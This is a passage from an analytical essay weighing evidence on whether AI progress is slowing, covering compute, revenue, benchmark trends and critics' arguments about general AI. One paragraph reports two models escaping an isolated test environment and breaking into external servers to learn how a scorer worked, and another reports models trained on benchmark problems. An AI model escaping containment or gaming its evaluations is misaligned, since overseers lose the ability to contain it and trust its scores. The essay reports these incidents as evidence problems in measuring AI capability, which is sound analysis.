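The episode is evidence that in 2025 an extra dollar bought more improvement in post-training than in pre-training, and that progress can continue for a time without larger training runs. It does not show that larger runs had stopped helping, because OpenAI never released a model that combined GPT-4.5's scale with the full set of new techniques. OpenAI's estimated spending on research compute, including experiments, still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

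Like Ord, Epoch AI expected this inexpensive growth to end once post-training used about as much compute as pre-training, probably in little more than a year. It therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless good data and training tasks proved harder to find than expected.

### Whether revenue can pay for further growth

Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown roughly as fast as their spending on compute, or faster. Anthropic's annualized revenue (revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February 2026. These figures are unaudited and don't measure profit. In December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2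 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion.

The companies also borrow against future revenue. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, including $34.5 billion for chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed most of the chip debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which would also be repaid last in a default. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the constraint on compute in the near future.

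That conclusion is reasonable for the next year or two, but the arrangement is fragile. The guarantors are suppliers who profit from the same boom, so disappointing revenue would hurt them just when lenders needed their help. The large cloud companies also have less room to absorb losses. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

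In the longer term, customers have to earn enough from AI to keep paying for it. According to Constantin, a panel of 12 experts convened by Stanford University concluded in November 2026 that "AI is not yet paying its way". The panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and considered the compute for leading models too expensive. Rapid revenue growth does not refute this, since customers may be paying for benefits they expect but have not yet seen.

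Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. If spending on AI reached $10 trillion a year, companies would need to recover the equivalent of a sixth of all wages, which they could hardly do unless AI was already doing a large share of the world's work. The cost argument is therefore strongest if AI becomes useful enough to attract $1 trillion a year in spending but not useful enough to justify $10 trillion.

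## Whether measured AI progress has slowed

Limits on data, money and power are reasons to expect AI progress to slow at some point, and several critics have said that it already has. Some mean only that larger models bring smaller gains than before, while others suggest that AI will soon stop improving. The first claim can be true while AI keeps improving, as long as developers scale up faster or find other methods.

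### What the critics predicted

The best-known early prediction came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, who published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. Marcus has since described his claim more narrowly than the title, which suggests that progress was about to stop. In a 2025 keynote reported by R&D World, he said he had argued that scaling was "not a law of the universe" and would not solve AI's core problems. He added that the scaling laws, like Moore's law, are observed regularities and can run out.

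Marcus's 2022 prediction was wrong if it meant that AI would stop improving, since GPT-4 came out a year later and much stronger models followed. His main complaint, that AI systems often fail on material unlike their training data, is narrower and harder to test because no single number measures that weakness. His examples include models that mislabel the parts of an elephant or draw five hands when asked for three. He can also point out that many of the later gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, not just larger models. Richard Sutton, who wrote the classic essay in favour of relying on computing power, now praises Marcus's case against language models.

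In late 2024, Bloomberg reported that Orion, a large OpenAI model, had fallen short of the company's expectations, and other reports described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), an error-prone article written by Anthropic's model Claude, treats these reports as evidence of a general slowdown. But the reports concerned pre-training, and OpenAI was already introducing reasoning models, which improved in another way. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model of similar size without reasoning would have needed ten times the training compute to match the reasoning models on three tests of science and mathematics. The reports may well have been right about pre-training at the time, but they were a poor guide to what AI could soon do.

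OpenAI also kept working on pre-training. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a later run, code-named Spud, as the product of about two years of research. He said better pre-training makes every later stage of training easier.

GPT-5 revived the doubts in August 2025. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* reports that it made only marginal benchmark gains over its predecessor and that many users found it worse to talk to. Marcus, who had predicted a disappointment, called it "just okay". However, OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so its reception is weak evidence of what a larger model would have achieved. Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence that November. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", but he considered continued progress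 more likely.

Sara Hooker's essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* is mainly about model size. According to News Anyway, it argues that better training has let small models catch up with large ones. In 2024, for instance, Llama 3 8B outscored Falcon 180B, a leading open model of 2023, with about 1/22 as many parameters. Llama used about a fifth as much compute, a smaller difference because it trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. This supports the view that size is a poor guide to ability. But a fivefold reduction in compute in about a year is also rapid progress, so the example counts against a plateau in AI as a whole.

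Hooker also sat on the panel behind the November 2026 report of AI100, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, so the report is not fully independent support for her essay. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main conclusions. The first is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is running into limits on data and compute, which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. The last is that the pace of development has been unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five years should be just as surprising.

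Constantin reports the first conclusion under a headline about scaling "running out of road". She adds that the panel expects the next advances to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. AI100 therefore predicts a change in how AI improves, without predicting that it will stop improving. That is compatible with the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which finds that AI capability is not levelling off.

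### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is the broadest of the main measures. Epoch AI collects the scores of many models on many tests. It assumes that each model has a capability *c*, and that each test has a difficulty *d* and a steepness *a*, related by:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A statistical procedure finds the values of *c*, *d* and *a* that best reproduce all the scores. Models do not all have to take the same tests, because the tests they share with other models link them, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

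These are the index values for four leading models, from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model:

| Model | Date | Index | Points gained per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

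The last column depends on which models one picks, so Epoch's own trend estimates are more reliable. Epoch estimates that the best score has grown by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. It also found that the score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. On this measure, progress sped up in 2024 and has been roughly steady since. Even GPT-5 scored well above o1, which was released eight months earlier.

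### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, has grown even faster. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, most of which involve software, and then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

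| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%, only about a third of one doubling. In METR's January data, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are about four months, still shorter than the long-run figure.

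METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. This makes the measure much less useful from the spring of 2026 onwards. A horizon of 16 hours in March would have reached 64 hours by November if it doubled every four months, but would still be 16 hours if progress had stopped in March. METR could not reliably distinguish these cases with its present tasks.

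### Puzzles and mathematics

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, one of these tests, the system is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-5 solved about 10% of these puzzles in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77% in February 2026.

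ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so a system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes the model its observations and manages its record of past moves. ARC Prize uses the 63% from its standard harness to compare Astra with other models, because the higher score used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The difference between the two scores shows how much a harness can affect the score, but it does not measure progress over time.

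FrontierMath Tier 4 is a collection of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score on its 50 problems was about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version in September and then solved the only problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

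The two FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain most of the increase. Even if no answer to 42% of the original Tier 4 problems could have been marked correct, a perfect system would have scored 58%. Together with the other measures, the increase rules out the claim that AI stopped improving at any point between 2022 and September 2026, but it does not rule out diminishing returns.

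### What the scores leave open

The scale of the index is arbitrary. Epoch's formula would predict the same scores if 10 were added to every *c* and *d*, or if every *c* and *d* were doubled and every *a* halved. Epoch therefore has to set the scale by assigning chosen scores to two reference models. An increase from 150 to 167 may also be worth less to users than an earlier increase of the same size.

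The choice of scale affects whether progress appears to accelerate. Epoch's index has risen along a nearly straight line since 2024, while a time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year. Both measures may reflect the same improvement. They show that models are getting better, but not whether intelligence is growing at a constant, rising or falling rate.

A single test is more misleading still, because its score cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose that a model's capability rises by a steady 15 points a year, and that a test has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. The formula then gives:

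| Year | Capability | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 2% |
| 1 | 145 | 27% |
| 2 | 160 | 88% |
| 3 | 175 | 99% |

The scores alone would suggest a breakthrough in the second year and a plateau in the third, although underlying progress was steady. The rapid increases on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath are therefore weak evidence of acceleration, and the lack of further gains on a saturated test is no evidence of a slowdown. Stanford HAI warns that AI is outpacing the evaluations built to measure it and that the reliability of benchmarks is increasingly in doubt.

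Developers can also improve a score without making the model correspondingly more useful. Once a test is public, they can train models on similar tasks, and the answers may end up in the training data. One example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that performance on it rose from 60% to nearly 100%. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

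AI agents have sometimes attacked the evaluation itself. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models left an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat. METR investigated and found that the main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. Scores from agents that can reach or manipulate the scoring system need separate checks before they count as evidence of ability.

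These problems are most serious for individual tests. The Epoch index reduces them by combining many tests, but it would still rise too fast if developers trained towards most of those tests. METR's results could be inflated in the same way. Because several different measures all rose, such training is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though it may explain part of the pace.

### Steady gains from faster-growing inputs

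The inputs behind these scores have grown enormously. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI notes that the leading laboratories no longer report theirs, and that training compute, which outsiders can estimate independently, has continued to rise.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the index. If doubling compute adds the same amount, a gain of 15 points takes 3.3 doublings, or about ten times as much effective compute. That is close to Genewein's estimate of how much effective compute grows each year. One would therefore expect a straight line on the index if each equal gain required multiplying inputs by the same factor. On this reading, both the critics' claim that returns diminish and the optimists' claim that progress has not slowed are correct.

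Part of the faster pace since 2024 may also be temporary. If reasoning raised scores on tests in general as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, as it did on the three tests that MIRI cites, it would have added about 15 points, or roughly a year's progress at the recent rate. Developers can switch to reasoning only once, and the inexpensive early growth in reinforcement learning will also end.

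### Reliability and use in the economy

Progress on tests has not made AI reliable at everything people can do. According to Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*, the AI Index found that models capable of gold-medal performance in mathematics read an ordinary clock correctly only about half the time. AI agents failed about one in three tasks. Stanford HAI reports that the best score on OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer, was 66.3%, compared with 72.35% for people. Robots succeeded at about 89% of tasks in simulation but only 12% of household tasks.

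These failures support Marcus's complaint that ability is uneven. Brockman also calls today's models "very jagged", though he expects their weakest abilities to improve enough for AGI within a couple of years. But reliability can be low and still be rising. An agent that fails a third of its tasks may be much better than its predecessor. To show that reliability has plateaued, critics would need results from the same real tasks over several years.

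Medicine has little evidence of that kind. Nearly half of the clinical AI studies in the AI Index relied on exam-style questions, and only about 5% used real patient data. Good exam results are weak evidence that AI is improving care, and there is too little patient data to show whether it is or not.

Business use is also less advanced than headline adoption figures suggest. Mint reports that 88% of organisations had adopted AI, but The Decoder reports that AI agent use was still in single digits in nearly every business department. A company counts as an adopter whether an employee asks a chatbot to improve an email or the company hands over its accounts to an agent, although the second use requires far more reliability.

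Evidence from the labour market is mixed. The AI100 report, as described by Infobae, cites a Stanford study of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI already does part of the work, such as programming and customer service. By June 2026, their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of workers the same age in less affected jobs. A 2026 study by Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in such occupations but no increase in unemployment. In Denmark, AI had no effect on earnings or hours worked. AI may be substantially affecting some young workers, but it is not yet changing work on the scale its test scores might suggest.

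Consumers seem to be getting more value from AI. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was giving Americans $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion in early 2025, and that the median value per user tripled. These gains are hard to reconcile with a plateau in usefulness, although people may also have learned to use existing tools better.

AI's slow economic effects have at least two possible explanations. AI may be worse at real work than at tests, as Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data, or organisations may need years to change how they work. The first would be a serious objection to forecasts of AGI by 2030. The second would delay AI's effect on society, but a company or government determined to use AI for hacking or military planning could do so before the rest of the economy adapted. Aggregate figures for output and employment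 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What a real plateau would look like

A plateau means that measured capability stops rising, or rises much more slowly, although inputs keep growing. A slowdown caused by less money or fewer chips would look similar on a chart of capability over time, so researchers would have to look at the inputs too. With the earlier estimate of 4.5 index points per doubling of effective compute, the expected gains are:

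| Growth in effective compute | Expected gain in the index per year |
|---|---|
| Tenfold | 15 points |
| Fourfold | 9 points |
| Twofold | 4.5 points |
| 1.5-fold | 2.6 points |

If effective compute grew only fourfold and the index rose by 9 points, progress would have slowed because inputs grew more slowly, while the return on each doubling would be unchanged. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the index should rise by about 10 points a year even with no progress in algorithms. A rise of only 2 or 3 points would therefore mean that each doubling of compute added much less than before, which would support the critics.

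To show that AI progress had slowed, a slowdown would have to last for a year or more and affect several leading developers, including those using different methods. One disappointing model would not be enough, as GPT-5 shows. The slowdown would also have to appear on tests with room for improvement. Scores stuck at 40% on a new, carefully checked test would be far better evidence than scores stuck at 98% on an old one. METR would need enough tasks lasting days or weeks to see whether the time horizon had stopped growing, and records from real work would have to show the same pattern.

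OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, and OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. They made these decisions for safety reasons, so the decisions are not evidence of diminishing returns.

At the recent rate, the best score on Epoch's index would reach about 182 by September 2027. If it were still below 170 by then, despite another fivefold increase in training compute and with no major models held back, that would be the strongest evidence of a plateau since the predictions began.

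## Whether slowdown arguments also count against general AI itself

AI might plateau before it is able to disempower humanity, or long afterwards. An argument against an intelligence explosion does not establish when the plateau would come, because AI could also reach the human level through decades of ordinary progress. A critic who wants to conclude that general AI is not coming soon has to add claims about how far away it is and how fast researchers will approach it.

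### What Thorstad leaves open

Thorstad disputes only the predicted growth, not human-level AI itself. He thinks the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", whereas many AI researchers would reject a denial of human-level AI. He mentions a survey whose median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050. Fisher and Severini warn that about two-thirds of its respondents came from conferences run by the survey's authors, and that people who expect AGI may be more likely to answer such questions. This weakens the survey as evidence, but Thorstad's argument does not depend on it, because he grants human-level AI only for the sake of argument.

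In his October 2025 interview with Into AI Safety, he declined to forecast AI progress. He said that anyone who really knew where AI was heading would be trading on Wall Street instead of talking about it. He also criticised sceptics who declare that AI will never do something and see it done six months later. He did say that he often finds the grounds for expecting radically superintelligent AI soon too weak. But that doubt is about superintelligence, so critics who expect AGI to arrive late cannot cite him as having argued for their view.

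Believers have a poor forecasting record too. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, according to Fisher and Severini. In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, according to Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016).

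### Superhuman AI without an explosion

Despite the title of his paper, Walsh expects superhuman AI. In 2016 he predicted that it was 30 or 40 years away, or between 2046 and 2056. He argues only that its intelligence will not then grow exponentially, and he suggests that people may have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". His position is consistent, which shows that ruling out an intelligence explosion does not automatically rule out general AI.

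Some of his arguments don't bear on whether general AI will arrive. He points out, for instance, that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but people, not the speech systems, had improved deep learning. If AI never learned to improve itself, human researchers would have to do all the work, but they might still build general AI.

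His other arguments would also apply to human researchers. He suggests that intelligence may have limits, and sees no reason to think they are either close to the human level or far beyond it. He also suggests that an AI could improve itself forever but gain only a limited amount of intelligence. If each generation adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence never more than doubles.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that gains can shrink forever and still add up without limit. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose sum eventually exceeds any number. In the table below, intelligence starts at 1 and the first generation adds 0.5. The gains then either halve each generation, as in Walsh's example, or shrink as in the harmonic series.

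| Generations | Level if each gain is half the last | Level if gains shrink harmonically |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 3.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 8.20 |

Yampolskiy's mathematics is correct, but it gives little support to an intelligence explosion. If gains shrink harmonically, a tenfold improvement takes about 37 million generations. He also says returns are just as likely not to diminish at all, but he gives no evidence for those odds, and the history of research productivity suggests that diminishing returns are more likely.

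Whether general AI arrives depends more on how far away it is than on which of the two series progress follows. If general AI requires a level of 1.7, both series reach it in two generations. If it requires a level of 10, one series never reaches it and the other takes too many generations to matter in practice.

### Critics who do argue against early arrival

#### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They were answering Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045. Although their title concerns the singularity, their argument reaches human-level AI, as AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) shows by setting it out in steps:

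1. Human-level AI needs suitable software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get that software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. A detailed understanding of the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, because researchers have barely begun.

Allen and Greaves expect progress to slow rather than accelerate, because of what they call the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each advance takes longer. This resembles Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge, applied to the study of the mind. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they say a singularity will be "a very long time coming", but they do not claim it is impossible.

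Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objects that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. But simulating a brain requires knowing which details to include, and that takes some understanding.

Language models are a better counterexample. Their developers took the third route, creating something from scratch, without a detailed theory of the brain, and they still poorly understand how the finished models work. AI has improved rapidly since 2011, even though the complexity brake may well be slowing neuroscience. The brake would become relevant again if reaching general AI turned out to require insights that only the study of the brain can provide.

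In "The Slowdown Hypothesis", a chapter in the 2012 anthology *Singularity Hypotheses* (edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues), Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti reject the philosophical objections to human-like AI. But they take the then-recent history of AI and neuroscience to suggest that progress towards it is slowing. Their evidence predates deep learning's long run of successes, which began with AlexNet in 2012, so critics who want to use the hypothesis today need newer evidence.

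#### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research for decades, takes up an objection by the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). Bar-Hillel accused AI optimists of treating an early success as the first step on a path that leads all the way to the goal. Climbing a hill takes someone higher, but it doesn't guarantee that they can reach a far higher place by climbing on. Dreyfus thinks the AI researchers of the 1960s made this mistake. He believes their project was doomed from the start because they were trying to capture intelligence in explicit rules and representations.

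The history of AI gives the warning some weight. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Computers did eventually become better at chess than any human, so the warning leaves open whether AI will one day do what people predict.

Dreyfus's objection applies directly to Dung's reasoning. Dung infers from the gains between GPT-1 and GPT-4 that further scaling will probably lead to AGI, and this inference fails if the remaining progress needed differs in kind from the progress so far. Dung can reply that he is extrapolating from many gains across many abilities, not from one early success. This reply is fair, because a trend that has held over many orders of magnitude is better evidence than a single demonstration. Still, finding the first-step fallacy in an argument that AGI will arrive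 doesn't show that anything prevents it. Someone persuaded by Dreyfus should therefore become less confident that scaling leads to AGI, without becoming confident that it does not.

#### S-curves

The forecaster Theodore Modis holds that anything that grows under competition eventually meets a natural limit, so its growth follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then slowing again. Kurzweil drew much of the material for *The Singularity Is Near* from Modis's data on the growth of complexity. According to Fisher and Severini, Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curve will take to level off. He also expects each new technology to rise more steeply than the one it replaces.

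A critic who uses an S-curve to argue that general AI will not arrive has to say where the curve will level off, which is hard to predict. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population, though he presented the figure as notional. By early 2025 about 92% of Americans were online, and the share was still rising. Internet use was a favourable case because a percentage cannot exceed 100, whereas nobody knows the maximum for machine intelligence. Fisher and Severini conclude that a model of this kind assumes what it is meant to explain.

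On the standard S-curve, the logistic, yearly gains are largest at half the final level, so as long as they keep growing, the ceiling is more than twice the current level. METR's time horizon was still growing by more each year when METR could last measure it reliably, so on this model its ceiling is more than twice its value then. The same reasoning can't be used to estimate a ceiling for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has risen in a nearly straight line, as an S-curve does around its midpoint, but its zero is arbitrary, so "twice the current level" has no meaning. The shape of past progress is therefore very weak evidence about whether the curve will level off above or below human ability.

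### The premises the step needs

Allen and Greaves, Dreyfus and Modis each supply part of an argument that slower progress will keep general AI away. A complete version needs three premises:

- General AI is many improvements away.
- Research effort, compute and data will not grow fast enough to cover that distance before the deadline.
- No new method will make progress cheap again in the meantime.

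#### How far away general AI is

Falling research productivity matters most when the goal lies far beyond present knowledge, as Thorstad accepts, and nobody knows whether general AI is that far off. Even a small improvement in ability can require a large increase in resources. On the scaling law fitted by Kaplan and colleagues, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. For the first premise, the distance to general AI should therefore be measured by how many times inputs have to double, not by how close AI seems to human ability in conversation.

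The Epoch index can roughly illustrate this. At the earlier estimate of 15 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, an AI 30 points above today's best model would need 100 times the effective compute, and one 150 points above would need ten billion times. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the first increase would take two years and the second ten. If it grows 1.5-fold a year, they would take about 11 and 57 years. No one has established what score would correspond to AGI, or whether any would, so critics who say AGI is far away and optimists who say it is close are both guessing.

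#### Whether inputs can keep up

The second premise looks weak for the next few years. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, and limits on power, chips and money seem likely to slow that growth mainly in the 2030s. After that the premise becomes more plausible, but only in the sense that inputs will grow more slowly. If spending stays at a fixed share of the world economy and chips keep improving, compute still grows by about a third each year. AGI would stay out of reach until 2100 only if it is very far from current systems or if even this slower growth ends.

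Automated researchers are also an input to AI progress. They speed it up even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, as in the earlier model with r = 0.8. Critics of an intelligence explosion sometimes reason as if refuting it made automated research irrelevant. To extend the growth argument from an explosion to the arrival of general AI, they must show that automated research contributes little, not merely that its contribution falls below the threshold for an explosion.

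#### Whether a new method will appear

The third premise depends most on the deadline. Suppose, for illustration, that each decade brings a 10% chance of discovering a method that makes general AI easy to achieve. The chance of such a discovery is then about 4% by the end of 2030 and about 54% by the end of 2100. A critic of short timelines can therefore reasonably ignore such discoveries, but a critic of Dung's first premise can do so only if the chance per decade is very small.

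The argument that present methods can never reach general AI depends entirely on this premise. Dung lists several things that researchers have said language models lack: generality, the ability to combine concepts systematically, causal and symbolic models of the world, perception and a body, and the ability to learn from little data. He replies that current models typically already have some version of these. He thinks sceptics now have to name a specific capacity and explain why more scale would not produce it.

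A model can have some version of a capacity without having enough of it. For example, a model that can learn a new task from a few examples may still fail at tasks that any child would pick up. However, scores have risen rapidly on ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to learn unfamiliar games by playing them, and this supports Dung on this point. The rise makes it less convincing that what language models lack is the ability to learn in new situations, though it does not show that they lack nothing.

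Dung's demand puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, whereas Dreyfus would put it on the person who extrapolates. Neither side has to accept the other's rule. It seems fairer to ask for positive evidence both from someone who claims that humanity *will* be able to do something, as in Dung's first premise, and from a sceptic who claims that it will not. Someone with no firm evidence either way should give both claims a substantial probability.

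### Dung's replies

#### Arrival without an explosion

Dung anticipates the growth argument and cites Thorstad's version of it. He replies that his first premise doesn't require an intelligence explosion or superintelligence, since slow progress to AI that surpasses people in a few powerful areas could be enough.

This successfully answers the claim that slower growth rules out powerful AI. But removing the intelligence explosion also weakens the case that AI could overpower humanity. Dung's reasons for thinking it could include AI's ability to improve AI and people's willingness to give it control of important infrastructure. Without rapid self-improvement, his argument depends more on the other reasons.

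Thorstad makes this objection to risk arguments that don't rely on the singularity hypothesis. He cites growing agreement that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Showing that an AI could cause financial disasters or manipulate people is therefore not enough to show that it could disempower humanity. Human-level AI might arrive when predicted and still be unable to do so, in which case the first premise would be false even though AGI had been built. Dung's strong definition of "capable" makes the premise harder for him to defend, because it requires that the AI be sure to succeed if it tries.

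He can respond that millions of fast, coordinated human-level systems would be much more dangerous than one, and that humans came to dominate other mammals through cognitive advantages, not physical ones. But the comparison with other mammals cannot show how large an advantage AI systems would need to dominate a forewarned human civilisation.

#### The coincidence reply

Dung also replies that it would be "quite coincidental" if scaling stopped working shortly before AI reached human-level reasoning, since he judges that GPT-4 had already covered most of the distance from GPT-1 to that level.

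The less additional compute human-level AI needs, the more of a coincidence a plateau below that level would be. Suppose that scaling stops helping somewhere in the next 15 powers of ten of compute, with every point on that logarithmic scale equally likely. If human-level AI needs 100 times today's compute, the chance that scaling fails first is 2 in 15, or 13%. If it needs ten billion times as much, the chance is 10 in 15, or 67%, and a plateau below human level would not be a coincidence. The reply therefore assumes that the critic's first premise is false, so it is not independent evidence against that premise.

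It also depends on the assumption that nothing ties the plateau to the human level. Airliners have cruised a little below the speed of sound since the 1960s because drag and fuel costs rise steeply as a plane approaches it. Human ability could be a similar limit for systems that learn by imitating people. Because they imitate imperfectly, one would expect them to approach that level from below and stop just short of it. Fisher and Severini quote the economist Daron Acemoglu making a related point. Where there is no good information about the desired outcome, he says, AI mostly learns from what people do in similar situations, and he does not expect it to do better than they do.

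Walsh argues that human intelligence is one point on a range that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and that there is no reason for growth to take off at that point. Walsh unintentionally gives Dung a response here, because if he is right, there is also no general reason for growth to stop at the human level.

The imitation argument gives a specific reason to expect a plateau near human level, but it is weak in fields such as chess and programming, where a computer can check the results, and stronger in management or military strategy. Even if AI plateaus slightly below the best humans in those latter fields, Dung's argument could still succeed, because it requires AI to be superior only in enough areas that bring power. The coincidence reply is therefore reasonable against someone who grants that AI is already close to human ability and expects it to stop just short in every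 field, but poor against someone who thinks AI still has a long way to go.

### A worked example with two deadlines

A simple calculation shows how the same slowdown affects the claims about 2030 and 2100. Suppose that general AI needs more training compute than the largest runs at the end of 2026, and that the required amount is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 15 powers of ten. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds one-fifteenth to the probability that general AI has become possible:

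probability = (powers of ten gained since 2026) / 15

If compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2030, it gains 4 × log₁₀ 5 = 2.8 powers of ten, and the probability is 2.8/15, or 19%. If it then grows 1.4-fold a year for 70 years, it gains another 70 × log₁₀ 1.4 = 10.2 powers of ten. The total is then 13.0, and the probability by the end of 2100 is 13.0/15, or 87%.

| Growth in training compute | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
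|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year to 2030, then 1.4-fold | 19% | 38% | 87% |
| The same, but growth ends in 2035 | 19% | 24% | 24% |
| 1.4-fold a year from the end of 2026 | 4% | 23% | 72% |

An immediate slowdown (last row) cuts the probability for 2030 by almost four-fifths but the probability for 2100 by only about a sixth. The 2100 probability falls sharply only if growth stops, as in the middle row. A critic of AGI by 2030 can therefore rely on ordinary diminishing returns and rising costs, while a critic of Dung's first premise has to argue for something closer to a permanent halt.

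In this calculation, a missed deadline would also do little to lower the probability that general AI becomes possible by 2100. If compute grows as in the first row and general AI is still not possible at the end of 2030, the first 2.8 powers of ten are ruled out. That leaves 12.2, and growth up to 2100 covers 10.2 of them, so the probability falls from 87% to 84%.

These numbers depend heavily on their assumptions, which are not estimates. The next table varies the first scenario's assumptions one at a time.

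| Change to the first scenario | By 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 87% |
| The required compute lies in the next 5 powers of ten | 56% | 100% |
| The required compute lies in the next 30 powers of ten | 9% | 43% |
| Algorithms also improve by 9% a year | 20% | 100% |
| Algorithms also improve threefold a year | 31% | 100% |
| There is a 30% chance that no amount of compute suffices | 13% | 61% |

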